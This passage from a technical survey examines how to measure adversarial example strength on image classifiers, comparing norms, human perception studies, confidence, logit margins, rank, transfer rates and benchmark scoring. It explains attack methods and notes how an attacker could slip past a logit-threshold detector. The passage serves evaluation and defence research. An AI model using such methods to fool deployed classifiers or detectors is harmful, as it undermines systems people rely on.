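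Tanay and Griffin work out a case in which the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images. The distance from a class mean to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt, so it falls to about a sixth of what it was.

They found the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They varied the regularisation, a training penalty that discourages large weights. The tilt was about 4 degrees with the heaviest regularisation and about 83 degrees with very little. They also tried PCA whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. The error rate was 1.5%, slightly lower than without whitening, but the tilt was about 90 degrees. A perturbation of around 10⁻¹⁸, far smaller than an ordinary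 image file can record, was enough to change the classifier's answer.

The definition has an advantage over a plain distance because an angle does not grow with the number of pixels. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, although the changes looked much the same.

However, the formula does not work well as a measure of an individual adversarial example. It applies only to two classes, and reflection has no obvious equivalent when the boundary is curved. Because it scores a whole class at once, an image next to the boundary gets the same score as one far from it. A strength of zero does not rule out adversarial examples, because the class means can mirror each other when the individual images do not. The formula describes how far a classifier's boundary departs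 from the simplest one, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer mean. This helps explain why an accurate classifier can be fragile, but a tester can't use it to determine which of two altered photographs is the stronger adversarial example.

### Do small norms match what people see?

Each of these distances relies on a norm, and researchers usually justify a small norm by saying that people won't notice the change. Tanay and Griffin call the choice of ℓ∞ reasonable but arbitrary. A change to one corner pixel and the same change to every pixel have the same ℓ∞ size, but they don't look alike. Cornelius and colleagues show altered photographs of the Alps and a koala, each with an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16 out of 255. The change is easy to see in the Alps photograph but not in the koala one, even though the Alps perturbation has the smaller ℓ2 size.

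Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this on 399 people, in a separate study for each norm. Each participant named what 25 images showed. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only the model, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. For the ℓ0 study, a researcher edited the digits by hand. For the other two, a program lowered or raised the images' structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. The table shows how often people named the original class:

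| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

An image can therefore look different even when the norm of the change is small. These limits are high, since 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 now common for CIFAR-10, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits might prevent such images. They also show that the norm can be large when the image looks much the same, citing a slightly rotated or shifted photograph that still looks like the original although at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed and its ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

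People can notice a change long before they misname the object, so checking whether they still get the label right is a loose test. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for when a change first becomes visible. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation gradually and stopped when they could just see it. The study used three photographs and ten kinds of perturbation.

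If a norm matched human vision, all just-visible changes to one photograph would have about the same size in that norm. The ℓ1 norm measures size as the sum of the absolute changes. On a picture of a panda, the median ℓ1 size of a just-visible change was 1,068,581 for a perturbation in the FGSM direction but 8,928 for scattered dots, about 120 times smaller. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms failed similar tests.

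The norms in this family ignore where in a picture a change falls, although position affects whether people notice it. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, all by the same amount, either at random positions or around the cat's eyes. These norms all give the two versions the same size, so none of them can explain why people needed a change of 62 levels to notice the scattered pixels but only 37 to notice those around the eyes.

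The size at which a change becomes visible also varies from one set of images to another. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed photographs of birds to 330 people and asked whether each one had been altered. People almost always missed the alterations at 1/255, but spotted most of them at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered version of high-resolution photographs of faces, and at 4/255 they did no better than chance. The two studies used different attacks as well as different images, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

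Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their changes are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that take both images and text, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Ten people each chose the 20 images out of 40 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks by visibility, but they are not detection rates, because every image was altered and each person had to choose exactly 20.

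### What a perceptual distance adds

A perceptual distance is meant to be small when two images look alike to a person. A limit on this distance could allow a slight rotation that a limit on a norm would exclude, and exclude a visible blemish that the norm limit would allow. People seem to agree enough about which images look alike for such a measure to be possible. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 participants picked the images that looked closest to an original. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from the ranking by ℓ1.

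The available formulas don't come close to this ideal. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), often reported as a measure of image quality, is the ℓ2 distance in another form. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that, across 1,260 tests on medical images, PSNR ranked the altered images in exactly the reverse order of ℓ2, and SSIM ranked them in almost the same order as PSNR. Reporting all three therefore gives little more information than reporting ℓ2 alone.

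SSIM can also be badly wrong. Sharif and colleagues swapped the face of the actor Daniel Craig into a photograph of Judi Dench and got a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Adding noise to the original left Dench recognisable but gave a similarity of only 0.87.

Newer measures compare images using the internal features of a neural network, but that network may share the weaknesses of the model under test. Sen and colleagues used the distance between a network's features to measure just-visible changes to a photograph of a macaw. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered dots and 13.6 for PGD perturbations, although people found both only just visible. The PGD perturbations had been made to fool that same network, so a different network might have matched people's perception better. But an attacker who knows which network the measure uses can search for images whose measured distance from the original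 is misleadingly small.

*SCOOTER* (2025) compared many image measures with human ratings of examples from six attacks that do not limit the change to a small norm. None correlated reliably with the ratings across all six attacks. TOPIQ, one of the better measures, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 on one attack, but rarely passed 0.3 on the others and was slightly negative on one.

A norm is still the better way to set a budget, because anyone can compute it exactly and check that an attack stayed within it. A claim that nobody would notice the change has to be tested on people, under conditions that match the threat. Sen and colleagues let participants flip back to the original image, which makes small changes easier to spot. A moderator checking an uploaded photograph has no original to compare it with, so Redgrave and Czajka's test, which showed each image alone, is closer to that case.

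## Measuring strength by the model's confidence

Confidence is the probability the model gives to the wrong class after an attack flips the label, whereas distance measures how much the attacker had to change to flip it. Recording confidence takes no extra computation because the classifier already produces it, and for some attackers it is the right measure. But two examples with the same confidence can have very different logits, and a tester can change the confidence without changing any of the model's predicted labels.

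### Why an attacker may want a confident error

A small change to the classifier or the image can undo an adversarial example that has only just crossed the decision boundary. On the four-pixel image, FGSM with ε = 0.13 gives logits of 2.28 for class A and 2.32 for class B, so the classifier answers B with a confidence of 0.51. If retraining moves the weight on the first pixel from 3 to 3.1, the logit for A rises to 2.35 and the answer goes back to A. With ε = 0.3 the logits are 1.6 and 3.0, and the same retraining leaves B far ahead. Carlini and Wagner, who search over continuous pixel values, also note that saving the result as an image file slightly degrades it, because each value is rounded to one of 256 levels.

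Biggio and Roli therefore prefer what they call maximum-confidence attacks for security testing:

maximise max{fₗ(x′) : l ≠ k} − fₖ(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here k is the correct class, fₗ is the model's score for class l, and d_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker uses the whole budget to push the score of the highest-scoring wrong class as far above that of the correct class as possible. Despite the name, the formula maximises a difference between scores, not a softmax probability.

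Confidence also determines whether an attack succeeds when a defender rejects every input that the model classifies with confidence below some threshold. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing attacks, points out that an attacker facing this defence should prefer the more confident of two wrong answers. To attack a single image, the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, provided it is at least one half. With many images and limited computing time, knowing it helps, because the attacker can stop work on each image once the model's confidence in a wrong answer passes the threshold, after which more confidence gains nothing. Against a system that acts on the label alone, a wrong answer with confidence 0.51 does as much harm as one with 0.99, as long as the image and the model don't change.

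### The margin parameter κ

The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker choose a safety margin, κ, in advance. Once the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, the second term of the attack's objective stops falling, and the search can lower the objective further only by shrinking the perturbation.

A larger lead requires a larger perturbation. On the four-pixel image, with B as the target, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that achieves a lead of κ has size (1 + κ)/√18. This is 0.236 for κ = 0 and 0.471 for κ = 1. At κ = 1, the model's confidence in B is 0.73. Raising κ therefore makes an example stronger when measured by confidence but weaker when measured by perturbation size.

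κ fixes a lead over the runner-up, which is not the same as fixing a probability. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a lead of 5 is compatible with any confidence from 0.13, if all 999 rivals are tied, to 0.993, if only one of them matters. At a lead of 20 the confidence is above 0.99999 in either case.

κ can still separate examples when confidence no longer does. With ten classes, a lead of 10 already guarantees a confidence above 0.999. Yet when Carlini and Wagner tried their examples on a second digit classifier, the success rate went on rising until κ reached about 20, and on a defensively distilled classifier it reached 100% only at κ = 40.

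### What the softmax hides

Ozbulak and colleagues argue against using confidence because of this loss of detail. In exact arithmetic, the softmax probability approaches 1 but never reaches it. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, it rounds to exactly 1 once the target's logit exceeds the only other class's logit by more than about 17. If a paper reports confidence to two decimal places, a difference of 5.3 is enough to produce 1.00. An attacker can keep raising the target's logit after that without changing the reported confidence.

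They demonstrate this with a photograph of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labels correctly with a confidence of 0.99. They made three altered versions that the network labels "radio", each with a confidence of 1. The three are equally strong when judged by confidence, but their logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No genuine image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52 for any class, or above about 23 for "radio".

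This problem comes from rounding, not from the softmax itself. A tester could avoid it by computing the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), directly from the logits. With two classes, the log-odds is one logit minus the other.

Raising two classes together causes a different problem, which more decimal places would not cure. Consider three possible sets of logits for a three-class model:

| Logits | Highest logit | Lead over runner-up | Confidence |
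|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0.9999 |
| (40, 38, 0) | 40 | 2 | 0.88 |
| (40, 40, 0) | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The highest logit is four times as large in the second row as in the first, but the confidence is lower because the second-highest logit has risen even more. An attacker who raises the logits of two classes at once can therefore produce extreme logits while keeping the confidence anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and raising more classes allows even lower confidence. In an example from Ozbulak and colleagues, successive altered versions of a photograph of an apple have higher top logits and lower confidence. They describe this as disguising a strong example as a weak one.

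They also offer a proof that confidence cannot rise when another class's logit rises by more than the top class's. This holds when all the remaining classes already have negligible probability, as they do in the apple images, but not in general. Going from logits of (1, 0, 0) to (4, 3.2, 0) raises the second logit by more than the first, but confidence still goes up from 0.58 to 0.68, because the third class's probability falls from 0.21 to 0.01.

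They also wrongly attribute the raising of two classes in such examples to the Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack's formula rewards a wider gap between the target and the runner-up, so it gives no reason to raise the runner-up. They produced the effect with a separate procedure that follows the gradients of two chosen logits and gives more weight to whichever is behind.

### The experiment on three networks

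Ozbulak and colleagues tested whether confidence tracks an adversarial image's success on other models. They took 2,500 ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. For each network, they altered every image in two ways, once by raising the score of one target class and once by raising the scores of two, for 500 steps each. After each step they recorded the highest logit, the confidence, and whether the image also fooled the other two networks.

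Raising a single class brought the average confidence to 100% almost at once, and it stayed there while more and more of the examples began to fool the other networks. With two classes raised on VGG-16 and the examples tested on ResNet-50, confidence stayed near 60% throughout, although transfer kept increasing. The pattern was similar for every pairing of the networks. A tester could not have used confidence alone to distinguish an early example that fooled one network from a late one that fooled two.

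The experiment gives much less support to the idea that logits are the better measure. Its only limit on the perturbations was to keep pixel values between 0 and 255. An image will usually have changed more after 400 steps than after 40, so the logit and transfer may have risen together merely because both grow with the size of the change. Ozbulak and colleagues state that a penalty on distance would not alter the results for logits and confidence, but a comparison at equal perturbation sizes would have been more convincing.

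They also removed every example that had not transferred after 500 steps, which came to between 200 and 500 examples for each pair of networks. They attributed these failures to searches getting stuck. That may be right, but any removed example with a large logit would have been evidence against the logit as a measure of strength, and removing them all guarantees that transfer reaches 100% in the graphs.

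The comparison assumes that a stronger attack is one that succeeds more often on other models, which isn't true for an attacker with full access to the target. The mathematical problems that saturation and paired classes create for confidence do not depend on that assumption, so the case against confidence is sounder than the case for any particular replacement. Ozbulak and colleagues concede that logits alone are not enough, since the average top logit fell when they spread the attack over two classes. They ask for a measure that responds to both the size and the distribution of the logits.

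### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number changes the confidence but never the order of the classes, so the model gives every possible image the same label as before. The table shows the effect on the four-pixel image after FGSM with ε = 0.3:

| Logits multiplied by | Logits of A and B | Lead of B | Confidence in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 and 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
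| 1 | 1.6 and 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 16 and 30 | 14 | 0.9999992 |

A designer could make every adversarial example look weak by dividing the model's logits by ten, which lowers its confidence. The model would be no safer, because the smallest perturbation that changes its answer would be the same size as before.

Defensive distillation makes a network's logits much larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one, about 80 times as much. A lead of 20 in the distilled network is therefore equivalent to a lead of about 0.24 in the ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner also trained digit classifiers at a range of distillation temperatures, which determine how much the logits grow, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example.

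Rescaling is as much a problem for logits and margins as for confidence. If one example has a margin of 20 on one model and another has a margin of 10 on a different model, the tester can't tell which example is stronger without knowing how the two models' logits compare.

### Whether logits or margins do better

The highest logit is the weakest candidate for measuring confidence, because it can change while the softmax probabilities stay the same. Adding 100 to every logit, for example, turns (10, 0, 0) into (110, 100, 100) but leaves every probability unchanged. Such shifts seldom arise on their own. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* that the logits of trained classifiers nearly always add up to about zero. But there is still no common scale for what counts as a high logit. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require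 a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) found that the logits of genuine images differ greatly between VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and between classes within each network.

An extreme logit can also make an adversarial example easier to detect. The 2019 paper proposes a check that rejects an image if its top logit exceeds Q₃ + k · IQR. Three quarters of the logits for genuine training images of that class fall below Q₃, and IQR is the width of the middle half of those logits. With k = 3.9, the check rejected no genuine image on ResNet-50. The altered fox with a logit of 4,000 is the easiest of the three for this check to catch, although it is the strongest if strength means the top logit. The paper reports that the check covers 79% of the adversarial space for ResNet-50, which means 79% of the range of logit values, not 79% of adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about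 the check can evade it by keeping the top logit below the limit.

The lead over the runner-up has done better in later tests. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, fixed the perturbation budget, which the 2018 experiment had not done. They made targeted examples on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16 out of 255 and tested whether DenseNet-121, another classifier, also gave the chosen wrong answer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the target's lead rose quickly and then levelled off. Once the target's probability is close to 1, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, and further steps achieve little. Weng and colleagues got round this by dividing the logits by 5 inside the loss, so that a lead of 10 counted as a lead of 2 and the search kept going. They also tried a loss from earlier work that just raises the target's logit. The table shows the share of examples that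 fooled DenseNet-121 as intended:

| Loss used by the attack | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Target's logit alone | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| Cross-entropy with logits divided by 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |

The attacks that kept widening the lead went on improving after the ordinary one had nearly stopped. All three had the same budget, so a larger permitted change cannot explain the difference. But this result compares attacks using leads averaged over 50 examples, so it does not show that the example with the larger lead is the better one in any given pair. The gains also depend on the source model. From VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, the success rates after 300 steps were 0.3% for the ordinary attack, 13.9% for raising the target's logit and 7.8% for dividing by 5. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized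 Logit Calibration* (2024) describes the need to pick the best adjustment for each new source model as a practical drawback.

Another test is whether images with a larger lead also need a larger change before an attack succeeds. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) took 32 models trained to resist attacks and ranked each model's test images twice, once by the lead of the top class and once by the ℓ∞ distance at which an attack changed the answer. On 30 of the models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.68 and 0.85. A value of 0.75 means that the two rankings agree on about seven of every eight pairs of images. On the other two models, the correlation was only 0.43 and 0.28. A value of 0.28 means that the rankings agree on 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

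They then used the lead to pick out images whose label an attacker could change with a perturbation of at most 8/255. A cut-off that caught 95% of these images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the safe ones on 30 of the 32 models, and about 83% on the other two. A model's robust accuracy did not predict which group it fell into, so a tester has to check each model before relying on the lead.

These results are for unaltered images. They suggest that on most such models a small lead indicates a nearby boundary, but Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to later work. The results also don't make leads comparable between models, because rescaling a model's logits changes the size of its leads but not their ranking.

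For a linear classifier, dividing the lead by the length of the weight vector removes the scale and gives the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. In a deep network, the same calculation gives the exact distance only in the space of inputs to the last layer, where a short distance may correspond to a long one in pixels, or the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by recording the rank of the correct class after the attack instead of the size of the logits. A rank of 1 means that the correct class is still first, and 1,000 means that it is last among the ImageNet classes. They attacked ResNet-50 with three different losses, each of which succeeded on 100% of the images. The average rank of the correct class was 391 with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with their own loss, which pushes the correct class down relative to all the others equally. When they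 added random noise to the altered images, the average ranks fell to 33, 71 and 201, but the order of the three attacks stayed the same.

Rescaling a model's logits cannot change the rank of any given image, but it can change which images an attack finds. With cross-entropy, the average rank was 347 when Zhang and colleagues multiplied the logits by 8 inside the loss, and almost 1,000 when they divided them by 8. Anyone comparing two models by rank therefore has to check that a difference in logit scale has not weakened the attack on one of them.

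A high rank is also of little use to an attacker who only needs a wrong label. When Zhang and colleagues tested the three sets of examples on DenseNet-121, the success rates were 76.5%, 75.4% and 75.8%, even though the ranks on ResNet-50 had been far apart. Rank matters more when a system gives several answers, such as a photo search that returns its five best guesses, because the attacker then has to keep the correct class out of all five.

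## Measuring strength by success on other models

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target has to make adversarial examples on some other model and hope that the target gets them wrong too. For this attacker, confidence and rank on the other model are only clues. A transfer test measures the outcome itself:

1. The tester chooses a source model, on which the attack runs, and one or more target models, which the attack never consults.
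2. The tester selects images that all of these models classify correctly.
3. The attack alters each image within a fixed budget, using only the source model.
4. The tester saves the altered images, shows them unchanged to each target and counts the wrong answers.

The transfer rate is the share of altered images that a target model misclassifies. It excludes success on the source model, the one used to create the images, because the two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* compares over 100 attacks, most of them run on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, and I-FGSM, which takes ten smaller steps of the same kind, fooled it on 99.6%. On the twelve other models, five of them defended, FGSM averaged 28.7% and I-FGSM 21.7%, because the repeated steps had fitted the perturbation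 to ResNet-50. The benchmark's published averages, 30.3% and 27.7%, are closer together because they include ResNet-50.

### Why examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define the transferability of an example as the target's loss on it. They then ask how much a perturbation made on the source raises that loss. If the loss is roughly a straight slope near the image, the best ℓ2 perturbation on the source is a step of length ε along the source's gradient. The target's loss then rises by

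Δℓ ≈ ε · ‖∇ℓ‖₂ · cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. When the source and the target are the same model, cos θ reaches its maximum of 1, so under this approximation no transfer attack can do better than an attack with full access.

Suppose a second classifier for the four-pixel image has logits z(A) = 3x₁ + x₄ and z(B) = 2x₂ + 2x₃. It gives 2.8 and 1.8 on the original image, the same as the first classifier, and its boundary is also 0.236 away. But the two gradients are 60 degrees apart, so cos θ is 0.5. The smallest perturbation that brings the first classifier to its boundary therefore removes only half of the second one's lead. The attacker has to go twice as far in the same direction, to 0.471, to reach the second boundary. This is the size of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation for κ = 1, which is why a safety margin on the source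 helps examples transfer.

A third factor, how much the source model's loss depends on its particular training sample, affects whether the attacker finds a useful direction at all. Demontis and colleagues measure this by retraining the source on different samples of the same kind of data and checking how much its loss at a given point varies. If it varies a lot, the attack may find a point where the loss is high only for the trained copy it used.

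The experiments used handwritten 8s and 9s and Android malware, with several kinds of classifier, each in a simple, heavily regularised version and a complex one. The simple versions were harder to attack, but attacks built on them transferred better to other models. Source models trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. Transfer attacks came closer to the damage done with full access to the target when the gradients of the source and target were more similar in direction. The models were small, and the neural networks had only two hidden layers, so the advantage of simple sources may not carry over to large image classifiers.

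The size of the target's gradient doesn't depend on the attack. A transfer rate therefore depends on both the quality of the examples and the fragility of the target, so a tester can't compare rates measured on different targets. Measuring the loss instead of counting errors would add the scaling problem that affects logits.

### How much the images matter

The choice of images also affects the transfer rate. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. They attacked every image on every network with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and MI-FGSM, a variant of I-FGSM in which each step also continues in the direction of earlier ones. PGD and MI-FGSM had a large ℓ∞ limit of 38/255.

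Their test favoured the attacker more than the procedure above does. After every step, they checked the other six networks and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled each one. An attacker without access to the target couldn't know when to stop, so a test with frozen images would give rates no higher than these and probably lower.

To see how much luck was involved, they drew 1,000 images at random, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also sorted the images by the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest before any attack. A high ratio means that the model was already close to choosing another class. The table gives transfer rates for PGD on five pairs of networks, where ViT-B and ViT-L are the smaller and larger versions of the Vision Transformer:

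| Source → target | Lowest draw | Average | Highest draw | Average, tenth with lowest ratio | Average, tenth with highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 38.7% | 44.7% | 51.2% | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 61.7% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 21.3% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 5.4% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 28.1% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 41.2% | 47.8% | 54.8% | 5.6% | 94.0% |

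The paper's headline figure is a difference of up to 12.5 percentage points between draws, which matches its result for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L. However, its results include a larger difference of 13.6 points, from AlexNet to SqueezeNet.

These gaps are larger than the usual variation because they are between the highest and lowest success rates from 10,000 draws. With a true rate of 44.7% and 1,000 images per draw, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the extremes should be about 12 points apart. Two groups that each drew 1,000 images at random would usually get rates within about 4 points of each other. A claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance if the two attacks ran on different images.

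The difference between easy and hard images is much larger, and sampling error can't explain it. From ViT-L to AlexNet, MI-FGSM beat PGD by 94.2% to 34.2% over all images. But PGD scored 88.2% on the easiest tenth of images, higher than MI-FGSM's 80.6% on the hardest tenth. Picking images by hand, or keeping only those that suit one attack, could therefore reverse the ranking.

Some images change class even under perturbations that aren't designed to fool a network. Ozbulak and colleagues also applied random noise and uniform changes of brightness within the same ℓ∞ limit, and 9,615 of the 19,025 images changed class on at least one network. This weakens transfer as a measure of a single example's strength. An example may fool six networks because the original image changes class easily, so the tester should first check whether random noise of the same size has the same effect.

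Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out the easiest and hardest images. For attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, dropping the top and bottom quarters of images, ranked by the probability ratio, cut the spread from 12.5 points to 7.6. Running every attack on the same large random sample seems better, because it makes the comparison fair without removing the images on which attacks may differ most.

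### Which rankings survived a fair comparison

Even when two attacks are tested on the same images, one may be given more computation than the other. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) judged only about half of the earlier comparisons they reviewed to be fair. They reduced 23 attacks to their core techniques and compared them on 5,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

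The clearest reversal was among attacks that compute the gradient on randomly changed copies of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on details peculiar to the source. Papers on the later attacks had averaged the gradient over several copies but given the older attacks only one. From Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, VT with 20 copies beat DI with one, by 68.62% to 65.38%. When DI also got 20 copies, it reached 76.46%. With equal numbers of copies, DI, the earliest of the five, came out ahead of all its successors. The table shows transfer rates from ResNet-50 in the main comparison:

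| Attack | Change made to each copy | To DenseNet-121 | To Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | Resize and pad | 99.0% | 69.8% |
| TI (2019) | Shift | 96.9% | 63.0% |
| SI (2020) | Rescale pixel values | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| VT (2021) | Add random noise | 95.4% | 67.1% |
| Admix (2021) | Mix in another image | 86.7% | 53.4% |

The number of steps also affects the comparison. Momentum-based attacks such as MI-FGSM peaked within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds needed more, so stopping every attack after ten steps favours the momentum-based ones. Almost all the attacks also scored worse than plain PGD on five measures of image quality, despite the shared ℓ∞ limit.

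Other groups have built larger benchmarks. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) covers more than 30 attacks, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers over 100. In the 2026 benchmark, several newer gradient methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that adds VT to MI-FGSM. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 48.8% on models other than the source, compared with 34.9% for AdaMSI-FGM and 31.0% for AI-FGTM.

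The 2026 results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues on DI. Excluding the source model, Admix averaged 53.0%, DI 45.6% and TI 33.9%. But DEM, which applies much the same resizing and padding as DI to several copies and averages the gradients, reached 65.5% in the same benchmark. DI most likely scored below Admix because it used fewer copies, though the benchmark also added momentum to these attacks and stopped them after ten steps. I would trust Zhao and colleagues' ranking of the techniques themselves more, since they gave each attack the same number of copies.

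The ranking of attacks depends on the attacker's goal. Among the attacks that transform the input in the 2026 benchmark, OPS did best when any wrong answer counted, with an average success rate of 90.4% on the other models. L2T came second with 74.5%. When the target had to give a particular wrong answer, L2T did better than OPS, averaging 53.0% to 33.8%.

### When to use a transfer rate

Transfer is the right measure of an attack when the attacker has no access to the target, provided the test targets resemble the real one. Zhao and colleagues tested RFA, an attack that uses a source model trained on adversarial examples (an "adversarially trained" model). On DenseNet-121, one version of RFA had a slightly lower success rate than plain PGD, at 77.7% against 79.6%. On an adversarially trained target, the same version reached 62.0% and PGD reached 22.1%. That target misclassified 22.2% of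 the images before any attack, so PGD did not raise its error rate.

A transfer rate can badly understate the danger from an attacker with full access to the model. I-FGSM had one of the lowest transfer rates in the 2026 benchmark, yet it almost always fooled the model it ran on. A low rate is also poor evidence for a defence, because a defence can stop substitute attacks but not full-access ones, as happened with some defended ImageNet models. A high rate is good evidence against a defence, because an attacker with full access could submit the same images.

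A report of a transfer test should give:

- the source and target models, including the version of their weights, since newer weights for the ResNet models in a standard library are more robust than the old ones;
- how the tester chose the images, how many there were, and whether every attack used the same ones;
- the attacker's goal, the norm and budget, the number of steps and the number of copies, preferably with a plot of the transfer rate against steps;
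- each target's error rate on the unaltered images and on images with random noise of the same size;
- a separate result for each target, with a margin of error, and an average that leaves out the source;
- whether the targets saw saved image files or unrounded pixel values;
- the computing cost, since many recent attacks transfer better partly because they compute many more gradients per step.

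## Ranking attacks by success rate and computing cost

Extra computing can also determine which attack ranks higher when the attacks run directly on the target. An attack usually does better with more steps or restarts, just as repeated attempts on a language model succeed more often than a single one, so a ranking means little unless every attack was allowed the same amount of computing. Different common scores can also rank the same two attacks in opposite orders.

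### Three scores from one list of distances

Suppose a tester runs an attack on every test image and records d, the size of the smallest successful perturbation it found. Where the attack failed, d is infinite, and where the model was wrong from the start, d is zero. Three scores come from this list:

- The success rate at a budget ε is the share of images with d ≤ ε.
- The median perturbation is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images.
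- The security evaluation curve plots robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the success rate, against ε.

The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered images and falls as the budget grows. A perfect attack's success rate would equal Bastani and colleagues' adversarial frequency. A real attack's curve always lies on or above the perfect attack's curve.

Now take four images that the model classifies correctly, and two attacks that need different perturbations to fool it:

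| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation needed for each image | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2, 2, 2, 6 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 2 |
| Success rate at budget 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Success rate at budget 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Success rate at budget 6 | 75% | 100% |

Attacks A and B have the same mean, A has the better median, and only B succeeds on every image at budget 6. A would look far stronger in a paper that tested at budget 1, but B would look better in one that tested at budget 6.

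Real curves cross in the same way. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared I-FGSM with its momentum variant, MI-FGSM, on CIFAR-10. MI-FGSM did better at smaller ℓ2 budgets, but I-FGSM overtook it when both were close to a 100% success rate. The paper suggests comparing the areas under the curves over a stated range of budgets, and giving each attack its best settings at each budget.

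### How AttackBench scores an attack

Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report the success rate at one budget, while papers on smallest-perturbation attacks report the mean or median perturbation size, so the two kinds of attack are hard to compare. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) puts both on one scale.

They began with nine models. Five classify CIFAR-10 images and four classify ImageNet images, and each group has one undefended model. They ran the attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and on 5,000 ImageNet images, counting any wrong class as a success.

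Each attack can use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. Forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute the gradient, both count, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. When an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which stops the search without crashing the attack's code. The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation, because some programs return only their last attempt, even if an earlier one was better.

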